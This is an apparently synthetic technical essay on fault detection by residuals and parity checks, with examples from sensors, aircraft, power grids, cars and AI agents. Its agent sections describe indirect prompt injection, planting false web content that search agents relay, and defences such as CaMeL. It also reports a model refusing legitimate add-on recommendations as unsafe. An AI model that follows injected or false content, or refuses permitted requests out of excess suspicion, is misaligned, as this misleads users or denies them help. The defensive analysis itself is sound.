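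### Residuals and parity relations

The *residual* is the difference between the measured value and the predicted one:

r = y − ŷ

The residual is the difference y − ŷ between the sensor's reading, y, and the model's prediction, ŷ. If the sensor works and the model is accurate, the residual stays near zero. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides fault detection into two stages: generating residuals and deciding whether they indicate a fault.

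Suppose the thermometer is stuck at 15 degrees and the heater warms the room by 2 degrees an hour. After an hour of heating, the model predicts a reading of 17, but the thermometer still reads 15, so the residual is −2.

The same check can take the form of a *parity relation*, an equation among measurements that holds as long as everything works:

new reading − old reading − 2 × hours of heating = 0

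With the stuck thermometer, the left side is 15 − 15 − 2 = −2. Potter and Suman defined parity equations in 1977 for sensors that measure overlapping quantities at the same moment. Chow and Willsky extended them to relations across time, like this one. Frank, Isermann and Gertler, among others, developed the theory further.

No model is exact, so a residual can appear even when the thermometer is perfect. On a cold day the heater might warm the room by only 1.8 degrees an hour instead of the predicted 2, which would leave a residual of −0.2 after one hour and −2 after ten. Chow and Willsky proposed choosing relations by solving a minimax problem. Roughly, the designer works out the largest residual that modelling errors could cause under each candidate relation, then picks the relation for which that residual is smallest. By that standard, the one-hour relation is better than the ten-hour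 one.

A parity relation starts afresh from recent readings. An *observer* keeps a running estimate of the temperature, and after each reading it moves the estimate part of the way towards what the thermometer shows:

new estimate = prediction + K × residual

If the prediction is 17, the reading is 16 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 16.75. A *Kalman filter* is an observer that calculates K from the uncertainty of the prediction and of the sensor:

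K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the average squared error) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. A noisy sensor gives a small K, so the estimate follows the model more closely. If P is 0.04 and R is 0.12, K is 0.25. When nothing is wrong, the residual has a standard deviation of √(P + R), which is 0.4 degrees in this example.

### False alarms and missed faults

The program raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. Suppose it checks the thermometer once an hour, the residual follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, and a fault suddenly makes the thermometer read 1.6 degrees too high.

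| Threshold (degrees) | Average time between false alarms | Chance of detecting the fault at the first reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 hours | 98% |
| 1.2 | 15 days | 84% |
| 2.0 | 200 years | 16% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the program miss more faults. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the program checks. With a threshold of 1.2 degrees, checking every second would produce more than 200 false alarms a day. A more accurate model or a less noisy sensor reduces both false alarms and missed faults, because it makes normal residuals smaller.

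A fault becomes harder to detect if an observer misses it at the first reading. The estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the false reading each hour, so the average residual shrinks from 1.6 degrees to 1.2 and then to 0.9. Some designs therefore stop updating the estimate while a residual looks suspicious.

A slow drift may never cross the threshold. Suppose the thermometer's reading drifts down by 0.1 degrees an hour. Each hour the drift widens the gap between reading and prediction by 0.1 degrees, and the observer's correction closes a quarter of the gap. These effects balance when the gap is 0.4 degrees. After 50 hours the thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, but the average residual is still 0.4 degrees.

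Averaging many residuals makes a drift easier to detect, because random noise mostly cancels out while the effect of the drift does not. Over the first 25 hours of this drift, the average residual would be about 0.35 degrees, more than four times its expected random variation. By then the reading is already 2.5 degrees off. A heater slightly weaker than the model assumes could produce the same average even with a perfect thermometer. An occasional comparison with a freshly calibrated thermometer would show which is the cause.

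### Locating the fault

A large residual shows that something in the equation is wrong but doesn't identify what. Schiaparelli's consistency check, for example, could not show that the fault was in the orientation estimate rather than the radar.

Several residuals can narrow down the cause. Suppose an aircraft measures changes in height with a pressure sensor, satellite navigation and an inertial unit, and a program compares each pair. If the pressure sensor fails, the two residuals that involve it become large, while the one between satellite and inertial data stays near zero. A satellite or inertial fault would produce a different pattern.

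This method resembles voting, but it also works when no two sensors measure the same thing, provided that equations connect their measurements. Like voting, it identifies the good source as faulty if the other two of three go wrong by the same amount, much as the comparison on Lufthansa 1829 rejected the only working vane.

### Airspeed and wind on Air France 447

The computers on Air France 447 detected the blocked probes because the three airspeeds disagreed. If ice had lowered all three by the same amount at the same rate, comparing them would not have revealed the problem, although the wind calculation would still have looked wrong.

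When an aircraft flies directly into the wind, the headwind is its speed through the air minus its speed over the ground. In BEA's worked example, the aircraft flies at Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind. At 35,000 feet and standard temperature, Mach 0.8 is about 461 knots through the air, so the ground speed is 431 knots. (The airspeed display shows a lower figure, 272 knots, because the air is thin.)

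Now ice blocks the probe and the Mach reading drops to 0.3. The computed speed through the air falls to about 182 knots, so the computed headwind is 182 − 431 = −249 knots, a tailwind of 249 knots. The apparent outside temperature also rises from about −54°C to −31°C, because the aircraft uses the Mach number to correct its thermometer reading for heating by fast-moving air.

A program could calculate a residual from this by assuming that the wind has barely changed in the last few seconds. Adding the earlier headwind of 30 knots to the ground speed of 431 knots gives a predicted airspeed of 461 knots. The measured airspeed is 182 knots, so the residual is −279 knots. The check works even if every probe is blocked, because ground speed comes from inertial and satellite equipment that the ice does not affect.

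The wind does change over longer periods, however, especially near a jet stream. A threshold of 50 knots would allow for most of those changes but would miss a partial blockage that lowered the airspeed reading by 20 knots.

### Synthetic air data and SA-MCAS

A *synthetic air data system* uses relations of this kind to estimate airspeed or angle of attack without the sensor that normally measures it. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2024) reports that the Boeing 787 has such a system and that a US congressional committee presented evidence that one might have made the 737 MAX safer. The researchers designed a version of MCAS around this idea, called Semi-Autonomous MCAS (SA-MCAS).

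SA-MCAS estimates the angle of attack in two ways, one using the geometry of the aircraft's motion and the wind, and the other using a model of the aircraft's lift. If the estimates differ by more than a set tolerance, the program discards them. If they agree, it compares the left vane's reading with the estimate, then checks the right vane's if the left doesn't match. If neither matches, MCAS has no reading to act on and stays off.

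The SA-MCAS algorithm checks only the sensors, although Curran and colleagues describe it as choosing between the pilot and the automation. MCAS acts if an accepted reading indicates a stall, and otherwise the pilot keeps control.

The team tested SA-MCAS in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, alongside their own reconstructions of Boeing's original and revised software. A script supplied the pilot's inputs. They ran 225 takeoffs and 100 landings to check the simulation. With a vane offset of 15 degrees, they came close to the flight path of Lion Air 610, for which investigators found an offset of 21 degrees.

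In the sensor tests, one vane gave a fixed false value, a constant offset, or a growing error. In the pilot tests, the pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The team varied the conditions of each test to find the point where the aircraft could no longer recover.

| Limit of recovery | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset in one vane | 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
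| Pilot's reaction time when one vane falsely reads 18° | 2.8 s | No failure | No failure |
| Nose-up pitch in a pilot-induced stall | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Pilot's reaction time in a stall at 50° pitch | 5.6 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |

SA-MCAS did no better than Boeing's revised software in the sensor tests, because comparing the two vanes is enough when only one is wrong. It did better in the stall tests because it let MCAS activate repeatedly, not because it used synthetic air data. Allowing repeated activation also removes a safeguard, since a false reading that passed the checks could again make MCAS push the nose down many times.

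Synthetic air data should be most useful when both vanes give the same false reading. Curran and colleagues argue that SA-MCAS would handle this case, but their results table includes no test of it. Both estimates also use data from the units that process the vane signals, so some faults could affect both the estimates and the readings.

The experiments did not test slow drift either. In *Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?* (2023), an earlier version of the work, the growing errors lasted 30 seconds, whereas a worn sensor can drift over months. A real aircraft would also be harder to model than a simulated one, because ice on the wings or a wrong weight entered by the crew changes how much lift a given angle produces.

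### From physical models to a ledger

An AI agent that controls physical equipment can use a physical model too. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose how a chemical plant should recover from a fault. Ordinary software tests each plan in a simulation and checks it against the plant's safety limits. If no plan passes in time, a separate safety system takes over. The team evaluated the design only on simulated equipment. The design checks the action more than the reading, so if the simulation starts from a false tank level, a plan that overflows the real tank could pass.

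Most agents work with records, for which the useful relations come from arithmetic. Suppose an agent asks a bank's service about one day's activity in an account. It receives an opening balance of 1,200 dollars, transactions totalling −350 and a closing balance of 950. The opening balance plus the transactions should equal the closing balance, so the residual is

950 − (1,200 − 350) = 100

At least one figure is wrong, but this relation cannot show which. The residual would be zero if only the opening balance were changed to 1,300, only the transaction total to −250, or only the closing balance to 850.

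A second relation, that the opening balance should equal the previous day's closing balance, can identify the error. If the previous day closed at 1,300, the opening balance of 1,200 is probably wrong, because it appears in both failed equations and changing it to 1,300 satisfies both. If the previous day closed at 1,200, the opening balance is probably right, and the agent needs another check, such as adding up the individual transactions, to decide between the other two figures.

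One advantage of the ledger over the thermometer is that money adds up exactly. The threshold can be zero, or a cent to allow for rounding, so the check detects tiny errors without false alarms from noise.

The relation has to be true, however. Correct figures will produce a residual if the bank charges a fee that it leaves out of the transaction list, or if a card payment clears between the agent's request for the transactions and its request for the closing balance.

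The figures also need to come from separate sources. Suppose the service calculates the closing balance by adding its recorded transactions to the opening balance. If it loses a transaction, the transaction total and the closing balance are both wrong by the same amount, and the residual is still zero. An attacker who knows the relation can also change two figures so that they still agree.

Finally, the developer has to know how much disagreement is normal. That is easy for a ledger but harder for a payment in another currency, because the exchange rate may have changed since the agent looked it up.

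### Contracts for tool results

In software engineering, a *contract* states what a program needs and what it must return. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each of an agent's tools a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the agent can call the tool, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. For example, a flight-search tool might require a travel date and have to return a positive price. ToolGate adds a result to its record of trusted facts only if the result satisfies the postcondition, and otherwise discards it.

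Liu and colleagues guarantee that only verified results enter the record, but the guarantee is no stronger than the postconditions used to verify them. For example, a postcondition that requires only a positive fare would accept 400 dollars even if the ticket costs 600.

With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 90% of the financial analysis tasks in a benchmark of realistic tools, compared with 85% for the best rival method. This is weak evidence about silent faults, because the tasks were not designed around false results and ToolGate also changes how the agent finds and selects tools.

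Developers can draw on a tool's documentation to specify contracts, as Liu and colleagues did, or have a program infer them from past calls. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, took the second approach, using 400 fault-free runs of a benchmark called ToolMaze. Their program looks for patterns such as these:

- A value in the request, such as an order number, reappears unchanged in the result.
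- A number, such as a price, is always positive.
- A text field, such as an order's status, always has one of a few values.
- One of two dates never comes before the other.
- One number is always the same linear function of another, g = αf + β.

The linear pattern g = αf + β is a parity relation, with the residual g − αf − β. If sales tax is 8%, for example, the price with tax is always 1.08 times the price without it. The program accepts the pattern if it fits at least four samples containing at least three different values. Since a straight line can pass through any two points, the third value may be the only test of the pattern. If all the samples came from one state, the program could adopt that state's tax rate and flag correct prices from another.

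Panthi and Abdelfattah used a relation much like the ledger's for a simulated shop. Unless a customer cancels an order, the net payment must equal the total price of the items. *Contract2Tool* (2026) describes another way to learn from past calls, by comparing the recorded state before and after each one. Its contracts help determine which tools to offer the agent next, but not whether a result is true.

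On the harder ToolMaze tasks, the learned contracts flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier detector that used only the tools' published data formats flagged 55% of faults and 18% of correct results. In the thermometer example, a more accurate model would likewise catch more faults and flag fewer correct readings.

However, the benchmark's faults may have been the kinds that the contracts catch best. Detection fell to about 46% when Panthi and Abdelfattah tested faults based on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the types of contract. In one set of runs, the contracts caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that altered plausible text.

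Even a false-alarm rate of 1.39% can be a problem if faults are rare. Suppose one tool result in 1,000 is false. At the ToolMaze rates, 1,000 results would produce about 14 false alarms and 0.8 correct alarms, so about one alarm in 18 would be real. If the harness discarded every flagged result, as ToolGate does, it would throw away about 17 correct results for each false one. Outcome Monitors passes the flagged result to the model with a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools to try. A false alarm then does less harm, but the model has to decide whether to use the result.

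## Deliberately falsified readings

Voting and model checks catch a faulty sensor when its readings contradict those of its neighbours or the physics of the machine. But an attacker who knows the checks can choose false readings that agree with one another, and can try again after a failure. Calculations that assume random faults are therefore of little use for estimating the risk of an attack.

### False data injection in a power grid

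A power grid's operators cannot measure everything they need to know, so a computer estimates the grid's state from meter readings around the network. The main unknowns are the voltage angles, the timing of the alternating voltage at each substation relative to a reference point. Differences in these angles drive power along the lines. Operators use the estimate to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more.

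In a common simplification called the DC model, the readings depend on the angles through a linear equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x the list of unknown angles, and e the list of small meter errors. H is a matrix, or table of numbers, that gives how much each angle affects each reading. H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The computer finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and reports bad data if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large.

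Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, extended a 2009 conference paper in which they showed how to change the estimate without changing the residual. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by c. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, which is exactly how the meters would change if the true angles had moved by c. The best fit moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

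(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack.

For example, suppose lines connect three substations, A, B and C, in a triangle, and C is the reference with an angle of zero. In suitable units, the power on each line equals the difference between the angles at its ends, so the meters on the three lines measure A's angle, B's angle, and A's angle minus B's.

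| | Meter A–C | Meter B–C | Meter A–B | Estimated angles (A, B) | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 5 | 3 | 2.3 | 5.1, 2.9 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Fault in meter A–C | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | 6.43, 3.57 | 0.57, −0.57, −0.57 |
| Attack on meters A–C and A–B | 7 | 3 | 4.3 | 7.1, 2.9 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The faulty meter makes the residuals almost six times larger. The attacker adds the same error of 2 to meter A–C but also adds it to meter A–B, which moves the estimate of A's angle by 2 and leaves every residual unchanged. Two accidental faults would go unnoticed this way only if both meters happened to be wrong by nearly the same amount.

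Power engineers already had methods for handling several related bad readings at once, but according to Liu and colleagues, those methods all relied on the same residual test to detect them.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know H and control enough meters, which in the triangle means any two. In general, with m meters and n unknown angles, controlling any m − n + 1 meters is always enough.

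A well-chosen set of meters can be much smaller. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker trying to put a specific error into one angle usually needed only 10 of them. When any error would do, an ordinary PC found an attack using four meters in about a tenth of a second.

The practical obstacles are more serious than the mathematical ones. H changes whenever maintenance or a breakdown takes equipment out of service, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd.

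Liu and colleagues cautioned that the DC model is inaccurate for large grids, which may limit an attack based on it. But a more accurate model does not remove the weakness. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) constructed false readings that satisfy the nonlinear equations of the full AC model, and residual tests could miss those too. A residual test checks whether some possible state of the grid could have produced the readings, and the attacker chooses readings that meet this condition.

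The operator needs to protect only some of the meters. In the triangle, securing meters A–C and B–C is enough, because those two determine both angles and any change to the third would be inconsistent with them. In a larger grid, securing a subset of meters is enough if those meters alone could determine all the angles.

### How many false sensors a system can survive

In the triangle, the computer can detect that one of the three meters is false but cannot identify which, because a fault in any of them produces residuals of equal size.

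In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi worked out how much redundancy a computer needs to recover a system's true state. They assumed that the attacker controls a fixed set of sensors and can make them report anything, and they ignored ordinary noise. The computer can recover the state despite attacks on q sensors only if any two different states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

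Suppose a tank has four thermometers, and an attacker may control two of them. Two read 20 degrees and two read 30. Either the tank is at 20 and the second pair's readings are false, or it is at 30 and the first pair's are. Both explanations fit the data, so no algorithm can choose between them. Recovery therefore fails once half the sensors give false readings. A fifth thermometer would give the accurate ones a majority.

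A majority of genuine readings is not always enough, however, because some sensors may not measure the quantity in doubt. Suppose a train has two position sensors and three speed sensors. The speed sensors can't show where the train is, since they would give the same readings on a train travelling at the same speed one kilometre away. If one position sensor is false, the train's location is therefore uncertain, even though only one of its five sensors is false. With a third position sensor, the train could tolerate one false sensor of either kind.

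Readings over time can add redundancy. A series of positions reveals speed, so the position sensors also help to check the speed sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all linear systems, in the mathematical sense of "almost all", a computer can correct for false readings from just under half of the sensors, which is the maximum possible. The train is an exception, and real machines often are too, because engineers install sensors for particular jobs.

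Even when recovery is possible in principle, it can be slow. The best general method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings, and no known algorithm does this quickly for large systems. A faster method works only under stronger conditions. Fawzi and colleagues showed that if any controller can keep the system stable despite the false sensors, a computer can also recover the true state from the same readings, so a better controller would not avoid the limit on recovery.

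### Stuxnet and a misdirected yacht

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed while playing back readings it had recorded during normal operation, so the operators' screens showed nothing unusual.

The attacker does not need to know H or any other model of the plant for a replay attack like this. The recorded readings were once true, so they have plausible values, change at plausible rates and agree with each other. The attack works best on a process meant to run steadily, since an old recording would look wrong if the operators had just changed a setting.

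In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated a different attack on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the cooperation of those on board. The researchers broadcast counterfeit GPS signals that gradually overpowered the real ones, then slowly shifted the position the yacht's receivers calculated. The crew saw what looked like drift and corrected for it, which turned the yacht away from its intended course. The navigation equipment gave no alarm. Each false position was close enough to the previous one to seem reasonable, as were the readings from the slowly drifting thermometer.

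### Defences that change the problem

Effective defences make it harder to produce a convincing false reading. A tighter threshold would not have stopped either attack.

One defense is to authenticate the channel. The sensor attaches a code to each message, calculated with a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. A counter or time stamp inside the message prevents an attacker from replaying an old one. This protects the reading on its way to the controller but not the measurement itself, so an attacker who holds a lit match under a thermometer can still make it send a false temperature with a valid code.

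A second defence is a secret test signal, which Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009 as protection against replays. A thermostat could run the heater for an extra minute at random times. A real thermometer would show a small rise after each extra minute, while a recording from last week would show rises at the wrong times or none at all. The extra minutes make the heating slightly less steady. The test fails if the attacker can see the commands to the heater and calculate how the room should respond.

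If a system compares sensors that work on different physical principles, an attacker has to falsify several readings at once. The yacht's crew could have estimated their position from the compass heading and the speed through the water, neither of which depends on satellites. Currents make such an estimate less accurate over time, so a patient attacker could still hide a small shift in position, but not an arbitrarily large one.

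Signed messages would help an AI agent in much the same way as they help a controller. A signature can prove that a bank balance came from the bank, but not that the bank's record is right. A rough equivalent of the test signal is to mix questions whose answers the developer already knows in with the agent's real ones. That would expose a tool that is broken for everyone, but not one that gives false answers only in selected cases. *Trust No Tool* (2026) points out that an agent usually has to judge a tool by its past behaviour, which gives an attacker a reason to provide a tool that behaves well at first.

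### Instructions inside a tool result

A false temperature reading can only mislead a thermostat about the temperature. An AI agent is more vulnerable because the user's request and the tool's output both reach the model as text, and the model may treat a sentence in a web page or email as an order. Through this kind of attack, called *indirect prompt injection*, one poisoned source can affect any tool the agent can use, including tools unrelated to that source.

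*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what had happened.

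The contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

The contestants could read the conversation that their text would enter and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates don't measure how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. But a low rate per attempt offers limited comfort when attackers can easily try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

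### False content without instructions

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any orders. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two airline ticket sellers. One seller's page tells the agent to ignore competitors, while the other falsely promises to refund 90% of the fare after three days. A filter that looks for commands might catch the first page, but the second contains only a false statement.

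Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 misleading documents on subjects such as finance, health and charity, and asked whether each document belonged in a summary for the user. The models passed on between 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 98.3% of them. They passed on documents about fake charities most often, at 99.5% on average.

Adding a sentence that refuted the document reduced these rates, and a warning about its source usually reduced them further. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 90% to 45% with the refutation, to 25% with the warning, and to 6.7% with both. But Schlichtkrull supplied the correct refutation each time, whereas an agent would have to find one. He notes that the best automated fact-checkers correctly judge only about 60 to 65% of real claims. All 60 documents were attacks, so the test does not measure how many honest documents the models would reject after similar warnings.

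*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test. The researchers gave 13 models a search tool and 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the top search results with pages promoting a product or service chosen by the attacker. The agents could also read the genuine results and search again. An attack counted as successful if the agent recommended the promoted product or service.

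| What the attacker planted | Average success |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% |
| One page from a fake authority | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A fake authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

The hidden instructions were much weaker than those in the competition, where people could revise an attack after seeing the agent's response. The table is therefore better evidence that false content works than that injected instructions fail. Overall success also varied greatly by model, from zero against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash.

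Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two apparently different sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made little difference. The attacker had written all the pages, so counting votes by origin would help only if the harness could detect the common author, which the attacker has every reason to hide.

The wording of a page matters as well as the number of pages. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) found that agents rejected true claims twice as often when those claims contained cautious scientific phrases such as "results suggest", so a liar can gain an advantage by sounding certain.

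Asking the model to check its own answer is a weak defence. In the technology cases where an attack had succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a separate model that saw only the question and answer rated it at 0.30. A prompt that told agents to examine and compare sources worked better, reducing the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Flash from 31.4% to 24.6% and against MiniMax M2.7 from 17.4% to 6.1%.

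Making an agent more suspicious can lead it to reject genuine information, just as lowering a residual threshold can cause more false alarms. Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. Without an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but when the researchers planted false pages, it recommended a non-existent add-on every time and supplied the command to install it.

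### Separating data from instructions

Some developers assume that the model will sometimes obey a malicious instruction, so they design the surrounding system to limit the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The general rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

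The simplest version of this defense for an agent that takes several steps is to set the plan before the agent reads any outside data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to John Doe, then before the model sees any calendar entry, it decides to read the calendar and email John. An entry containing an instruction to delete files has no effect, because deleting files is not in the plan.

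A stricter design uses a *privileged* model, which can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model, which reads that text but has no tools. If the task requires an email address from a web page, the quarantined model extracts it and ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can have the software send a message to the address with that label, but never receives the address, so the page's text cannot influence its next decision.

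CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this further. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, which a special interpreter runs. The program calls the quarantined model to extract information from untrusted text. The interpreter also enforces rules about what each tool may do with the data, such as who may receive a private document.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, using GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against an undefended agent and never against CaMeL. But without attacks, the undefended agent completed 83.0% of the tasks and the agent with CaMeL 53.6%. During attacks, the agent with CaMeL completed more, 54.5% compared with 50.0%. These comparisons are approximate, because the CaMeL figures come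 from its developers and Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them.

CaMeL can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that delays with CaMeL and a similar defence were 10 to 100 times those of an undefended agent. The paper's own defence, also called AttriGuard, tries to determine whether the user's request or the untrusted text caused each tool call. An agent using it took about three times as long as an undefended one.

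Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, in which a second model removes suspicious instructions from each tool result. This filter also stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test, and the agent using it completed 74.1% of tasks when there was no attack. However, they argue that the attacks in existing tests are too weak. A filter that stops all of them might still miss a better-disguised instruction. CaMeL's protection does not depend on recognising the instruction, which is a good reason to prefer it where a mistake would have serious consequences.

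Fixing the plan in advance works poorly when the agent has to read something to learn what to do. A programmer's agent may not know which file to change until it sees an error message, and a user may want it to follow the steps in a colleague's email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most defences cannot support such tasks. Asking the user to approve each new step restores some flexibility, but tired users may approve steps without reading them.

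### The false value that remains

Even a perfect separation of data from instructions does not make the data true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious calendar entry could still change the contents of the email to John. The assistant would send John the right kind of message, but with the wrong schedule in it.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a broader requirement, that an agent's decisions should depend only on the parts of untrusted data relevant to the task. This would exclude a seller's flattery or a hidden command but not a false price, because an agent comparing sellers should consider their prices.

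Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a builder's invoice. The agent's program reads the amount and sends it to the builder's account, which the user saved earlier. Text in the invoice cannot redirect the money to another account or make the agent search the user's email. But if the builder bills $4,800 for work priced at $4,300, the program pays $4,800, and a $5,000 payment limit would not stop it. Comparing the invoice with the quote the user accepted would reveal the extra $500, as long as the builder cannot edit the agent's copy of the quote.

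## Automotive standards for plausibility monitoring

Industry standards expect carmakers to plan for failures in an accelerator pedal's sensors, its wiring and the computer that reads it. Carmakers therefore have much less choice about checking the pedal than a developer has about whether an agent compares a builder's invoice with the quote.

In older cars, a steel cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into a petrol engine. In most modern cars, sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer opens the throttle with an electric motor. A false reading could therefore make the car accelerate.

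### Two sensors in one pedal

A working group of German carmakers developed the E-Gas monitoring concept, a shared method for plausibility monitoring. It calls for two sensors that produce different voltages at the same pedal position. In many designs, the second sensor gives half the voltage of the first. Toyota used a constant gap instead. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), a study for the US road-safety regulator, the second sensor in the Toyota Camry's pedal read 0.8 volts higher than the first.

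The Camry's computer checked both range and correlation. The first sensor had to read between about 0.4 and 4.8 volts, and the two sensors' readings had to differ by 0.4 to 1.2 volts. If a mismatch lasted half a second, the computer recorded a fault code. With the pedal released, the sensors normally read 0.8 and 1.6 volts, and the throttle was fully open once the first sensor reached 3 volts. The table applies these limits to example readings.

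| Situation | Sensor 1 (V) | Sensor 2 (V) | Gap (V) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal released | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Accepted |
| Pedal partly pressed | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | Accepted |
| Pedal released, sensor 1's wire broken | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Rejected on range and gap |
| Pedal released, sensor 1 too high | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 | Rejected on gap |
| Pedal released, direct short between outputs | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | Rejected on gap |
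| Pedal released, both sensors 2.4 V too high | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | Accepted, throttle fully open |

The two sensors use different voltages so that a short between their outputs can be detected. A short makes the two readings equal, which would look normal if the sensors were identical.

If two pedal sensors disagree, their readings alone don't reveal which one is wrong, but closing the throttle is usually safe either way. On the Camry, the throttle opened only if both sensors indicated a pressed pedal, and either one could close it.

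### The function and its monitors

Good readings are no help if the computer miscalculates, so E-Gas divides the software and electronics into three levels.

Level 1 is the function itself, which converts the pedal position into a demand for torque, the engine's turning force. Suppose the driver presses lightly and the right demand is 60 newton-metres, but a software error produces 200. Level 2 is a separate program that calculates the most torque this pedal position could justify, say 80, and estimates the engine's actual torque from measurements such as airflow and engine speed. If the estimate stays above 80, level 2 cuts the engine's power. Because level 2 needs only an upper limit, it can ignore fuel economy and smooth gear changes, which makes it simpler than level 1 and easier to test.

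Levels 1 and 2 usually share a processor, so a fault in it could affect both. Level 3 therefore adds a separate chip that regularly sends the processor test questions. The processor can answer correctly and on time only if it is running the monitoring code properly. After repeated wrong or late answers, the chip disables the throttle motor.

Engineers use this pattern, called an *independent monitor*, in many other machines. The monitor is simpler than the function it checks and has its own way to stop that function. But levels 1 and 2 both rely on the pedal reading, so a false reading that passes the range and correlation checks will cause errors in both.

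The Camry also had two processors, and the throttle motor ran only if both were working, but NASA noted that the second processor did not repeat the main processor's calculations or test the raw sensor values. If the main processor had opened the throttle by mistake while otherwise behaving normally, the second might not have detected the error. NASA's engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a fault that could cause this and found none.

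### Limp-home operation

The Camry had a series of fallbacks that depended on what had failed, rather than stopping the engine after every fault, which could leave a car stranded in traffic.

| What the system detected | Response |
|---|---|
| One pedal sensor failed | The other sensor controlled the throttle, which opened at most about 15 degrees above idle |
| Neither pedal sensor was usable | The engine idled |
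| The throttle motor or its position sensors failed | The motor lost power, and springs held the throttle slightly open |
| The pedal was released but the engine exceeded 2,500 rpm | Fuel stopped until the engine slowed to 1,100 rpm |
| A processor failed, or the throttle stuck with too much air flowing | The engine stopped |

When one of the two sensors fails, the first response is *limp-home mode*, which gives the driver enough power to reach a safe place. The mode limits the throttle to 15 degrees of its normal 84, which greatly reduces how far readings from the remaining sensor can open it. It also closes the throttle when the driver presses the brake, in case the second sensor fails too.

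The fuel cut also protects against faults that no other check has detected, because it slows the engine without using the throttle. It cannot help if both sensors falsely indicate that the pedal is pressed.

### Could a short look like a pressed pedal?

The regulator asked NASA whether electronic faults could explain drivers' reports of Toyotas accelerating by themselves. NASA's engineers found that certain pairs of faults could produce the same signals as a pressed pedal.

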